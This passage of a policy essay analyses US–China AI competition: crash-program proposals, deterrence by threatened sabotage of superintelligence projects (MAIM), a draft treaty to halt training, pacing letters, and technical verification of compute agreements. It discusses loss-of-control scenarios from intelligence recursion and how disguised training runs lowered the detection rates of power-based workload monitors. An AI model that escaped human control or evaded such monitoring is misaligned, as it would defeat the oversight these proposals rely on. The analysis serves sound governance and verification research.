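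The chapter also contains plenty of evidence that China wants to lead in AI. China's government adopted a plan in 2017 to become a leader by 2030, and it has spent heavily on chips and data centers. But the plans the commission describes for chips, computing power, models and data are about economic growth, self-sufficiency and military uses. They don't include a project to build AGI before the United States does, so they don't show that China is in the race the commission recommends.

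Commissioner Jacob Helberg replied by pointing to China's rapid progress towards AGI, according to Digital Watch. Kuiken's advice to expect surprises soon looked better, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released models in January 2025 that were stronger than many Americans had expected. By 2026 Anthropic estimated that American models were months ahead of China's, though it had its own reasons to stress the threat.

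This is good evidence that Chinese companies can follow quickly, but weaker evidence that the Chinese government is racing to build superintelligence. Kuiken's argument doesn't really require evidence of a government race, because he wants to act before it appears. But the same reasoning would justify a crash program however little China was doing. Acting early also carries a risk if a crash program might provoke China to start its own.

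Lovely's criticism applies less to Aschenbrenner because he didn't claim that China was already racing. In 2024 he thought the best Chinese models were comparable to those of second-tier American companies, and wrote about what would happen "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI". He expected China to compete by building power plants faster, making adequate chips in large numbers, and stealing American algorithms.

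He saw a very reasonable chance that China could produce good enough chips at large scale within a few years, but the projections Anthropic cites still put Huawei far behind Nvidia. His warning about American secrets has held up better, if Anthropic is right that Chinese developers stay close behind American ones partly by distilling their models.

His claim that AGI could arrive by 2027 also drew criticism. Kannegieter (2024), writing in the online publication *Lawfare* that August, argued that it rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. He also had an investment fund built on the same thesis, as Kannegieter noted. Since then, AI has taken on a growing share of AI research, which makes an intelligence explosion easier to take seriously than it was in 2024. But that doesn't settle how to respond, and Amodei cites the same development as a reason to slow down.

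### Relying on an American victory

Some critics accept that superintelligence may come soon but object to a strategy that depends entirely on the United States building it first. They worry that a declared race would speed up China's efforts and alienate allies, and would leave the world without shared rules if the United States lost. They would instead combine export controls with gradual safety measures and international cooperation.

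*Against Aschenbrenner* argues that Aschenbrenner's story helps create the danger it describes. The paper draws on Nathan Sears's study of how governments responded to possible existential threats in the twentieth century. Sears found that governments often failed to remove these threats because they treated them as matters of national defense instead of dangers to all of humanity. On this view, when influential Americans call cooperation fanciful and victory essential, they give Chinese officials more reason to race and make cooperation less likely.

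Aschenbrenner would answer that he is mostly predicting. He expects China's leaders to notice superintelligence because of soaring AI revenues, enormous data centers and the automation of software engineers, which they could see without reading his essays. This is a reasonable reply to the charge that one writer could start a race, but it is less convincing as a defense of a government program. China would learn that AI was valuable from rising revenues alone, while a new Manhattan Project would also show it that the United States was trying to gain a decisive advantage over it.

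When asked about the danger that humans could lose control of AGI, Kuiken accepted that there would be risks along the way but said he would rather the American government had this capability than the Chinese government. That preference doesn't address Tegmark's objection that both sides lose if nobody can control the system.

Aschenbrenner argues that a lead makes safety possible, because a country that is two years ahead can stop for six months without losing its lead, unlike one that is only two months ahead. He considers a close race the most dangerous outcome, and expects that in such a race the United States would rush through the intelligence explosion with no margin for safety.

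His plan therefore depends on getting a large lead. If Anthropic's estimate is roughly right, the United States is closer to the close race he fears than to the two-year lead he wants. A crash program might widen the gap by protecting American secrets and concentrating resources. It might also lead China to start its own, and both countries could then move faster with the gap unchanged. *The Manhattan Trap* is largely about this danger. Aschenbrenner offers no separate plan for a race that stays close, and he thinks a good enough treaty would be unlikely in that case.

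## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Aschenbrenner's plan depends on a large American lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that other states would try to stop any country from using such a lead to build superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI when the paper came out in March 2025.

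*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that rivals would threaten to sabotage a state's project to build superintelligence. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which nuclear powers hold back from attacking because each could destroy the other in return. The paper also covers keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and strengthening American chip manufacturing.

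Hendrycks explained the timing in a podcast, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). He said China had come much closer to the United States in AI over the previous year, so he no longer thought a plan to race ahead was robust.

### Why success and failure both threaten rivals

Suppose an American project is about to build superintelligence. If the Americans keep control of it, they could use it against China, perhaps to locate Chinese nuclear submarines or build a missile defense that makes Chinese warheads useless. If they lose control, the AI endangers China along with everyone else. China therefore has a reason to stop the project in either case, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* explains.

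This reasoning avoids the question that divides Amodei from Tegmark. If c is the probability that the developer keeps control, the danger to a rival is roughly

danger = c × (harm from a dominant rival) + (1 − c) × (harm from uncontrolled AI)

If both harms are catastrophic, the danger is great whatever the value of c. An official in Beijing who thinks the Americans can control superintelligence will worry about the harm in the first term, and one who thinks they can't will worry about the harm in the second, but both may favor sabotage.

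Either term could still be small. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy points out that the first depends on a large gap between the two countries' AI. If Chinese AI stayed nearly as good as American AI, China would probably not be helpless. Delaney also doubts that an early superintelligence could disable every Chinese nuclear weapon, since China can keep its command systems off outside networks, and adds that a few dozen surviving warheads might be enough to deter an attack. The second term matters only if officials believe that AI could escape control. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more skeptical than their American counterparts that today's methods will lead to superintelligence.

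MAIM's proponents answer the first doubt by arguing that a small gap could grow quickly. They expect this to happen through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. Aschenbrenner calls a similar process an intelligence explosion. Hendrycks gives the example of a company with about 200 researchers that suddenly has 100,000 AI researchers, each working at 100 times human speed. That would be 50,000 times as much research labor, although the AI researchers would still have to share the company's chips for their experiments. People would also have little time to oversee the work, so a recursion could lead either to dominance or to a loss of control. Hendrycks therefore wants states to deter recursion most of all.

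### The ladder and the difficulty of defense

The paper arranges a rival's options on an escalation ladder, a term from nuclear strategy for steps of increasing severity. The ladder starts with espionage and rises through covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centers to broader hostilities, which may involve targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary and deny that the paper is a call to attack anyone.

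States have sabotaged one another's weapons programs before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear program, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These cases show that states are willing to sabotage a rival's program, but they are imperfect precedents. The United States and China could both retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Germany and Iran did not have. North Korea also built its weapons despite the sabotage.

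Sabotage looks easy because advanced AI depends on a few large, fragile things. Data centers for frontier models contain billions of dollars' worth of hardware and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that protecting all of this would take so much time and effort that the defender would fall behind in the race.

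The most ambitious defense would be to bury the data centers. The MAIM paper estimates that this would add several years to construction and bring the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. The owner would also struggle to replace the chips when better ones came out, and hackers and disloyal employees could still get in. Rivals could sabotage the site while it was being built, or threaten something else the owner valued.

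These are good reasons to think that a state in a close race would not have time to protect itself, but weaker reasons to think that it never could. If frontier projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes as dangerously unstable. A government would then have to choose between accepting a rival's project and risking a war.

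Hendrycks therefore doesn't want American AI companies to try to make themselves impenetrable to Chinese intelligence. He said on the podcast that this would take many years, damage their competitiveness and make the standoff less stable. This is nearly the opposite of Aschenbrenner's advice. It is also hard to reconcile with another recommendation in the MAIM paper, that developers guard their models' weights against theft by terrorists and other rogue actors. Companies would need security good enough to stop a criminal group but not a superpower, and every improvement would make the superpower's work a little harder.

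### Whether the standoff is the default

The MAIM paper calls this standoff the default. It argues that spying and sabotage are relatively easy, that this already produces a form of deterrence, and that states only need to recognize their situation. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an article by the same authors published in Time that week, is more cautious and says they expect MAIM to become the default as nations recognize the possibility. On the podcast, Hendrycks said he was describing where the world might be later, and that he didn't think China had considered the idea yet.

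The cautious version is easier to defend, because a threat that nobody has considered cannot deter anyone. A reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter passed on a related point from the writer Robert Wright. If AI is advancing as fast as many people project, a rational adversary should already be sabotaging American projects, but there was no obvious sign of that. Rivals may not share those projections, or may prefer to keep up by stealing American research.

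Delaney divides the prediction into three claims and estimates how likely each is, given the ones before it.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | about 70% |
| China then sabotages American AI enough to delay it by at least six months | about 60% |
| The United States then backs down instead of risking a world war | about 60% |

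Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM works as predicted. The figures are one analyst's guesses, but even a more generous 80 percent for each claim would give only a 51 percent chance.

But deterrence doesn't require certainty. Delaney's first two estimates imply a 42 percent chance that China would seriously sabotage an American project. A president considering a crash program might find that risk unacceptable, especially if it came with a risk of war. So MAIM could influence decisions without being the default, if leaders believed the threat.

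Rivals would also need good information about each other. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that the threat of sabotage may be the default, but says it is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and can sabotage it. Critiques such as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* express doubt that rivals could see enough.

### Why the authors reject a crash program

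The MAIM paper describes the USCC's proposal for a new Manhattan Project as a bid for a strategic monopoly. The original project depended heavily on secrecy, and Hendrycks thinks a modern one could not be secret. Satellites would spot a trillion-dollar data center in the desert, and people would notice if several hundred leading researchers disappeared. He adds that a substantial share of the top researchers at American AI companies are Chinese nationals. Excluding them would weaken the project, and he thinks Beijing could pressure those with family in China.

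China would therefore know about the project long before it succeeded. The paper argues that China would try to disable the project rather than wait for the United States to dominate China or lose control of a superintelligence. A project meant to secure American dominance could then start a conflict before it produced anything.

Aschenbrenner foresees the same temptation, but hopes that good security and a generous offer will get the United States through this period. He and Hendrycks disagree partly about engineering, since Aschenbrenner thinks a government could protect the project and Hendrycks thinks it could not do so without losing its lead. They also disagree about what China would risk. If a US threat of severe retaliation would make China back down, a crash program might survive even with poor defenses.

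The case against the crash program doesn't depend on whether anyone can verify a treaty. Better information about the American project might make things worse for its supporters, because China would know better when to interfere.

A private company on the verge of an intelligence recursion would threaten China about as much as a government laboratory would, though a government project would state its purpose more openly. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Amodei's remark that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" as evidence that companies are planning for a recursion. The long lead that Amodei and Anthropic hope for could therefore provoke sabotage if it began to look permanent.

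The MAIM paper nevertheless agrees with Amodei about chips. Writing in Time, its authors call for stronger export controls and for the United States to treat AI chips "more like uranium", with careful records of where they go. They say they want to keep computing power away from dangerous people, but the same records would help inspectors check a declaration of chips under a treaty.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

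Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to follow a history similar to that of nuclear weapons. The United States had the atomic bomb to itself for only about four years, and once both superpowers had large arsenals, each accepted that it was vulnerable to the other. In 1972 they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defenses against missiles, because a superpower with a good enough shield might be tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a similar understanding not to fortify data centers.

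The proposal also borrows city avoidance from nuclear strategy. Nuclear planners came to prefer military bases to cities as targets, and states could likewise build large data centers in remote places, so that an attack on one, or on the power plant that supplies it, would harm fewer people.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires much better information about a rival's work than nuclear retaliation does. Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), a nuclear power responds after an attack, which is unmistakable. A state practicing MAIM has to act preemptively, before its rival finishes building a dangerous AI system, and must judge from incomplete evidence how close the rival is. It could attack a harmless project or wait too long to stop a dangerous one.

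MAIM requires less information than MAD in one respect. Under MAD, a country has to know who attacked it before it can retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that sabotage can deter even if the victim never finds out who was responsible, because a developer that expects to lose its project has less reason to start it. But the victim might blame the wrong country and retaliate against it.

The threshold for action is also less clear. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at the point where a large fleet of AIs develops the next generation of AI without human help. Delaney replies that a country could approach this point gradually, through slightly larger training runs and slightly more automation, so no single step would seem worth a confrontation. But he thinks an unclear threshold can still deter, since Russia has to be careful with its aircraft near NATO countries even though it doesn't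 know exactly what would get one shot down.

The penalty is also smaller than in nuclear deterrence. Nuclear war would destroy the attacker's country, but a state whose AI project is sabotaged may lose only the project. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state that gives in to the threat also loses the project, so it might as well go ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a determined state would have to spend heavily on defenses, and that the threat could steer it away from the riskiest methods. On this account, MAIM might slow a race even if it could not prevent one.

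### Treaties without verification, and inspection under threat

The MAIM paper makes two statements about verification that seem to conflict. The first is part of its case against a moratorium, in which the major powers would stop developing AI either immediately or once tests revealed a dangerous capability. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is implausible because militaries want many of those capabilities. They add that even a treaty would be "toothless" without verification mechanisms, since each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own. They also expect states to break any treaty not backed by the threat of force. They argue that deterrence can stabilize the situation "without lengthy treaty negotiations".

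The other statement comes in their advice on maintaining the standoff, where they argue that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections, so it doesn't have to rely on espionage alone. Inspections would also protect ordinary AI services. A government that cannot tell whether a data center is answering customers' questions or building a superintelligence might attack it as a precaution, so the owner has a reason to let inspectors in.

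The paper compares this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed observation flights over their territory to show that they were not hiding military preparations. Both that treaty and the ABM Treaty had to be negotiated, so the stable form of MAIM would probably need some of the diplomacy that the basic form avoids.

The paper proposes using AI for the inspections. An AI system inside the data center would examine the code and commands its operators use, then report only whether the facility was keeping to the agreed limits. This could help with the secrecy problem raised by the imagined 10^25 deal, because the parties could restrict what the AI reports, whereas human inspectors can't easily forget the trade or military secrets they see. The paper calls the idea speculative. Both governments would have to trust that the inspecting AI was competent and that nobody had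 tampered with it, and they would need a way to confirm that the operators were not hiding other work from it.

The two statements are compatible if the first describes the methods available in 2025 and the second describes what states could develop later. The text supports this reading. The MAIM paper objects to the absence of verification mechanisms but doesn't claim that they are impossible. It also cites research on how to verify AI agreements, proposes a method of its own, and predicts that states will adopt verification during the standoff. Hendrycks and Khoja later wrote that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaties but that "more stable forms include verification and enforcement".

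In the terms used earlier, the paper claims that agreements are not yet verifiable, not that violations are undetectable. MAIM itself depends on detection, because a state has to find a project before it can sabotage it, and the paper expects satellites to reveal large undeclared data centers. A small hidden site that inspectors and spies both missed would be as much of a problem for MAIM as for a treaty.

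The objection that violations would be detected too late also applies to MAIM. If an intelligence recursion produced a decisive advantage within days, rivals would have no more time to sabotage the project than to respond to a broken treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on projections that this would take months to years.

"Superintelligence Strategy" also argues that a voluntary treaty would be unenforceable, and this objection would remain even if inspections worked perfectly. MAIM offers a remedy, because the threat of sabotage could punish or stop a violator where a treaty alone would not. The same agreement could then use inspections to provide evidence of violations and the threat of sabotage as the penalty. This would be a harsh form of enforcement between nuclear powers, but it would offer an answer to Ikle's question about what happens after detection.

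### How the standoff is meant to end

MAIM is supposed to delay superintelligence until states can build it more safely. In their conclusion, Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI will make countries richer, that trade will give them more to lose from conflict, and that relations will gradually improve. Several countries could then together supervise a slow intelligence recursion, accepting only a little risk and agreeing beforehand how to share the benefits. On the podcast, Hendrycks said this would come much later.

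Unlike in Aschenbrenner's plan, China and the United States would negotiate before either had won the race, while each could still interfere with the other's project. This gives each side some protection against a broken promise.

Joint supervision would require much more access than deciding whether to attack a data center. The supervisors would have to know which experiments the project was running, how much freedom its AI systems had, and whether anyone was running a second project elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as a way to get through "some years" until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement.

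Sabotage may also become less useful over time. It works best against a few enormous data centers, and better algorithms could eventually let developers build dangerous AI with fewer chips spread across more places. The MAIM paper suggests AI-assisted inspections would help then too. Delaney thinks that whether a MAIM standoff could last for years or decades "depends crucially on verification", because a state that cannot confirm its rival's restraint will be tempted to break out first.

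## The case for an agreement with inspection

Some supporters of an inspected agreement want to use it to halt the development of superintelligence, perhaps for decades. Others don't want a halt now and may never want one, but they would like governments to have a working way to stop development before they need it.

### A halt led by the United States and China

The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out a halt in detail. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published it in November 2025. They think nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe. For readers who are less pessimistic, they argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify a halt. The Center for AI Safety reports that more than 50,000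 people have signed an open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence, organized by the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, developers in another country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Under the proposed agreement, the two governments would therefore lead a coalition, as the first members of its executive council, and try to bring in nearly every other state. They would offer security and access to AI infrastructure, and threaten sanctions if that failed. Each would also gather its own evidence of the other's compliance, so that neither had to rely on an international agency.

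The draft's strict limit would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, which is over the limit. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train new ones on that scale.

The coalition would track new chips from the factory and search for those already sold, using supply-chain records, power consumption, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues don't think voluntary declarations would be enough, because each government would assume that the other was holding chips back. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored site. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the usual training speed, they would take 18 days to reach the lower threshold and about five years to reach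 the upper one.

This margin would shrink if algorithms kept improving. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, the 16 chips could train a model in about three weeks that would once have taken them five years. A single discovery can also reduce the computation needed without warning. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced it by a factor of seven, or about two years' progress.

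The draft therefore restricts research that would make general AI more capable or undermine the monitoring. It exempts safe, specialized uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research, and would use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, rather than chip counts, to learn what those people were doing. Inspectors would also check that the permitted training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research.

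Monitoring research is probably the weakest part of the verification plan. Researchers can develop ideas with very little equipment, and a government could hide a small team much more easily than a data center. But the team would still need chips to test its ideas at scale, so the chip controls would limit what it could achieve.

The draft is also vulnerable to breakout, because countries would keep their chips. If the coalition dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose the milder terms to preserve today's AI services, and they hope strong verification and a willingness to enforce the agreement would be enough. Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to unspecified ways to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a forbidden project. These presumably include the kind of sabotage MAIM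 relies on, although here the parties would have agreed beforehand on what counted as a violation.

### What the halt would cost

Scher and colleagues concede several drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Inspections might expose secrets. The United States would lose its lead, which Amodei most wants to protect.

Governments could also abuse the power to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the current course carries a greater risk of authoritarianism, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. This argument is strongest if superintelligence is close. If it is decades away, people would live with the monitoring long before they faced the danger it guards against. The argument also depends on someone being able to control a superintelligence, which MIRI doubts, but it may persuade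 readers who share Amodei's fears about a dictator with powerful AI.

The draft acknowledges that neither government is worried enough to sign such an agreement, so it proposes starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and working up to the full halt. Arms control has often developed in stages, and governments could take the early steps without the political will that a halt requires.

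Scher and colleagues still warn against postponing the halt until dangerous AI appears. Nobody can reliably predict when that will be. Once such a model existed, governments would have to control how people ran it as well as restrict training, and this would take more intrusive inspection. By then there would also be more chips to find, and possibly secret state data centers.

They say the same would be true of AI that could do much of the work of developing better AI. This concern has become more immediate since they wrote. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May. People still chose most of the goals, so AI had not taken over the whole process, but there may be less time than in 2025 to negotiate a limit that covers only training.

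### Building a brake before deciding to use it

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a short letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Pacing means deliberately slowing AI development, usually by agreement, so that safeguards can keep up. The signers warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Society may need more time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Their central complaint is that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but they don't yet ask anyone to slow down.

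Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, but the signers disagree about whether anyone should use the tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but would rather have a plan than panic in a crisis. It also reports that John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, would like the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in.

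Some who want a halt consider the letter too timid. Nate Soares of MIRI called it "decent by the standards of 2024" but "still softpedaling", in remarks quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Soares compared AI to a bridge whose engineers disagreed about whether it would probably collapse or only might. He argued that the authorities would close the bridge immediately, and that the engineers would look foolish if they began a joint statement by praising the better commutes it could bring.

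The letter is good evidence that many people inside the companies want a way to slow or stop AI development, but it says little about how that would have to work. Anthropic had been more specific in June. It thinks a meaningful pause would require several well-funded developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. Each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree on what would trigger and end the pause, and who would decide whether those conditions had been met.

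Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or pause if such a system existed and the other leading developers verifiably did the same. It could pause alone immediately, but thinks this would do little except put another company in the lead.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing even if it has proof that the others have stopped, so someone would also have to punish cheating. Anthropic's conditional promise fits a different game, in which each company would prefer to stop as long as the others stop too. Verification could be enough in that game, because only doubt about one another keeps the companies racing. The real situation may have elements of both, since Anthropic also calls the incentive to defect quietly "enormous".

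Anthropic thinks violations would be harder to detect than in earlier arms control, because training runs are easier to conceal than missile silos and use general-purpose equipment. But it doesn't conclude that verification is impossible, and it plans to work with others on the systems a credible pause would need.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, responded to the letter with 23 recommendations, including research on verification. It looks for measures that would cost little, or be useful anyway, if automated AI research turned out to be harmless. It does not claim that the dangers justify slowing down now.

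IFP argues that better verification would allow narrower agreements. To get a reliable deal today, governments would probably have to use large-scale inspections or shut down data centers. With better methods, they could restrict the most dangerous research and leave other uses of AI alone. People who fear that talk of pacing will lead to a general ban on AI development therefore also have a reason to support verification research.

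IFP says that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification, even by some optimistic measures. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates AI, to lead a consortium with industry. The consortium would build and test prototypes, then oversee construction of a data center whose work outsiders could verify. A good cluster of chips for prototyping might cost tens of millions of dollars, while companies spend billions on a frontier data center.

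IFP also proposes a competition in which each team would receive a small cluster and make mock agreements with the others. Teams could win prizes for cheating without getting caught, or for proving that another team had cheated. This would be a more convincing test than asking the designers whether their own devices worked, although the teams would have far fewer resources than a government.

IFP would pursue this research while extending the American lead over China, which it estimates at about eight months. It thinks tighter controls on chips and distillation, among other measures, could increase the lead to more than two years in the best case, which would give the United States more time to manage the risks and more leverage in negotiations. The democratic lead strategy is therefore compatible with preparing for an agreement, at least at this stage.

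All of these proposals call for finishing the missing equipment because verification is still immature. Anyone who argues for racing instead needs a further premise, such as that the equipment could not be ready in time.

### Whether there is enough time

In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein (2026) lists lack of time as one of five great obstacles to AI arms control. He takes this point from Anthropic, which says that verification regimes for other technologies, such as the one for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, took decades to build and "We don't have that long." Goldstein thinks AI that can improve itself may be two years away. He considers China unlikely to cooperate, but still prefers a collective effort that is unlikely to succeed to doing nothing.

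The objection is serious. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that most verification methods needed years of research, and OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If the research takes that long and OpenAI meets its goal, some methods might not be ready until after the AI they are meant to restrain. But there may be more time. IFP cites a simple forecast by METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, in which AI can do more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032.

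Governments can also start developing monitoring devices and training inspectors before they have agreed on anything, and the United States doesn't need China's permission to do so. IFP points to Project Vela, an American military research program that developed ways to detect Soviet nuclear tests. Vela began in 1959, four years before the Partial Test Ban Treaty that it helped to verify. The treaty left out underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes, so the parties didn't have to wait until they could verify a complete ban.

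Vela is a less encouraging precedent on trust, because its satellites could watch for Soviet tests from space, while many of the methods proposed for AI require devices or people inside the other side's data centers. American engineers could build such devices in advance, but Beijing would be unwise to install them before its own engineers had taken them apart. IFP therefore recommends using the existing talks with China to discuss which verification technologies the two countries would use, well before deciding whether to limit anything.

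The INF Treaty suggests that governments can set up an inspection regime quickly once they want one. Moscow resisted inspections on its own territory until the mid-1980s, so the decades Anthropic mentions were partly due to political refusal. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in December 1987, and inspectors began work the following July. But they were checking missiles and bases, which is easier than working out what a chip is computing.

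American companies could gain some experience by monitoring one another first. In September 2026, lawmakers in the New York State Assembly (2026) urged the leading AI companies to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify. IFP thinks the threat of legal action might already let the United States enforce limits on its own companies. The verification methods could then be imperfect at first, because courts could compel the companies to produce evidence, which no inspector could compel China to do.

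Governments might still want a deal before the verification methods were ready. In that case, IFP expects intelligence agencies to do much of the checking, and wants them to start tracking foreign computing power now. Scher and colleagues would station inspectors where the chips are until better technology was available. An early agreement would be cruder and more intrusive than the ones IFP prefers. Lack of time is a stronger objection to selective pacing than to a complete shutdown, because it is much easier for inspectors to confirm that a data center is switched off than that it is doing only permitted research.

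## What monitoring can and cannot detect

A government that isn't ready to stop training large models might still agree to tell its rival when it trains one. Suppose the United States and China replace the ban in the imagined deal with a rule that either country may train a model with more than 10^25 operations if it announces the run beforehand and lets the other monitor it. Daley (2026) uses a similar agreement as his test case in *Proving the Negative*, an article for the online magazine War on the Rocks. He thinks it could suit two rivals that both expect to keep developing AI and want to avoid surprises. A country that expected a small lead to become a lasting monopoly would have little reason to sign.

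Governments might accept this duty more readily than a ban, but it needs much the same monitoring, because someone still has to check that no large run went undeclared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides the job into four questions. Is each declared run what the developer claims it is? Does it follow the rules? Are the chips in known data centers doing anything large that nobody declared? Does anyone have a hidden data center? The system is roughly as good as its weakest check, because a cheater needs only one of them to fail.

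Baker and colleagues consider only activities that occupy thousands of AI chips for several months. The hypothetical threshold is near the bottom of that range, because 3,000 H100s would take a little over three months to reach it.

### Finding large data centers

A data center with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment to match. Analysts look for that equipment in satellite images because it distinguishes a data center from other large buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable above 10 megawatts and doubtful below that.

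A government can locate large AI chip sites without access to the other country's territory, and private researchers already do so. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has located sites holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch used satellite images, permits and company documents, and looked only for the largest sites, so a government that also looked for smaller ones should find more.

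Satellites can confirm that a country's list of large sites is roughly complete, but inspectors have to go inside to learn what the chips are computing.

### Counting the chips

The simplest check inside a facility is to count the chips. Scher and Thiergart propose that each country register its AI chips and that inspectors check a random sample of them. The sample can be small. If an operator had removed 10,000 of 100,000 registered chips, inspectors who looked for 50 registered chips chosen at random would have a 99.5 percent chance of finding at least one missing. Cameras would watch the chips between visits so that the operator couldn't move them out and back.

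This requires no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart thought a registry could be working within a year. The difficulty is political, because the inspected country has to admit foreign inspectors and leave their cameras running.

Counting the chips at a site shows the most training it could have done. A site with 1,000 H100s can't reach 10^25 operations in less than nine months unless it works with other sites, but one with 100,000 could do so more than 100 times a year. Counting can therefore rule out large training runs at many small sites acting alone, but it can't show whether a large site has kept to its declarations.

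Chips could also report their own locations. A chip would exchange signals with servers in known places, and the time the signals took would show roughly where it was. Each chip would identify itself with a secret digital key, so anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought chips secure enough for this were at least two years away. They expected that a separate tamper-resistant processor, which could be fitted beside existing chips, would take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

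New chips are much easier to track than those already sold. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today. Millions of chips have already been sold, however, and nobody kept a central record of where they went.

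### Checking what declared chips compute

Suppose a data center with 100,000 H100s declares that it spent the whole year answering customers' questions. An undeclared training run of 10^25 operations would have used only 0.8 percent of its capacity that year. Baker and colleagues expect methods that measure chips from outside to have significant margins of error, and a run of this size could fall within them. If a treaty set its threshold at 10^27 operations, a secret run that reached it would use about 80 percent of the year's capacity and would be very hard to miss. A check that works well for a treaty with the higher threshold may therefore be nearly useless for one with the lower threshold.

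Inspectors could do better if they could both measure how hard the chips are working and recognize training. Training and answering questions draw electric current in different patterns, which a sensor can detect without reading the model or its data. Gargiulo and Kulp used these patterns to distinguish training from other work with 97 percent accuracy in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026). Rahman and Tajdari reached 98 percent with readings from the chips' own instruments. Kimpson reviews both results in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) and notes that some disguises worked against these methods. Against one of them, Rahman and Tajdari's detection rate fell to 43 percent. Gargiulo and Kulp's fell to between 48 and 88 percent, until a second test raised it to at least 98 percent.

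Kimpson's own experiment instead used software that learned how a particular chip behaved during its declared work and flagged anything that looked different, so it didn't need examples of forbidden training. He clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The software flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training he had disguised in five ways. When he inserted short episodes of training into ordinary work, it detected all 188, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

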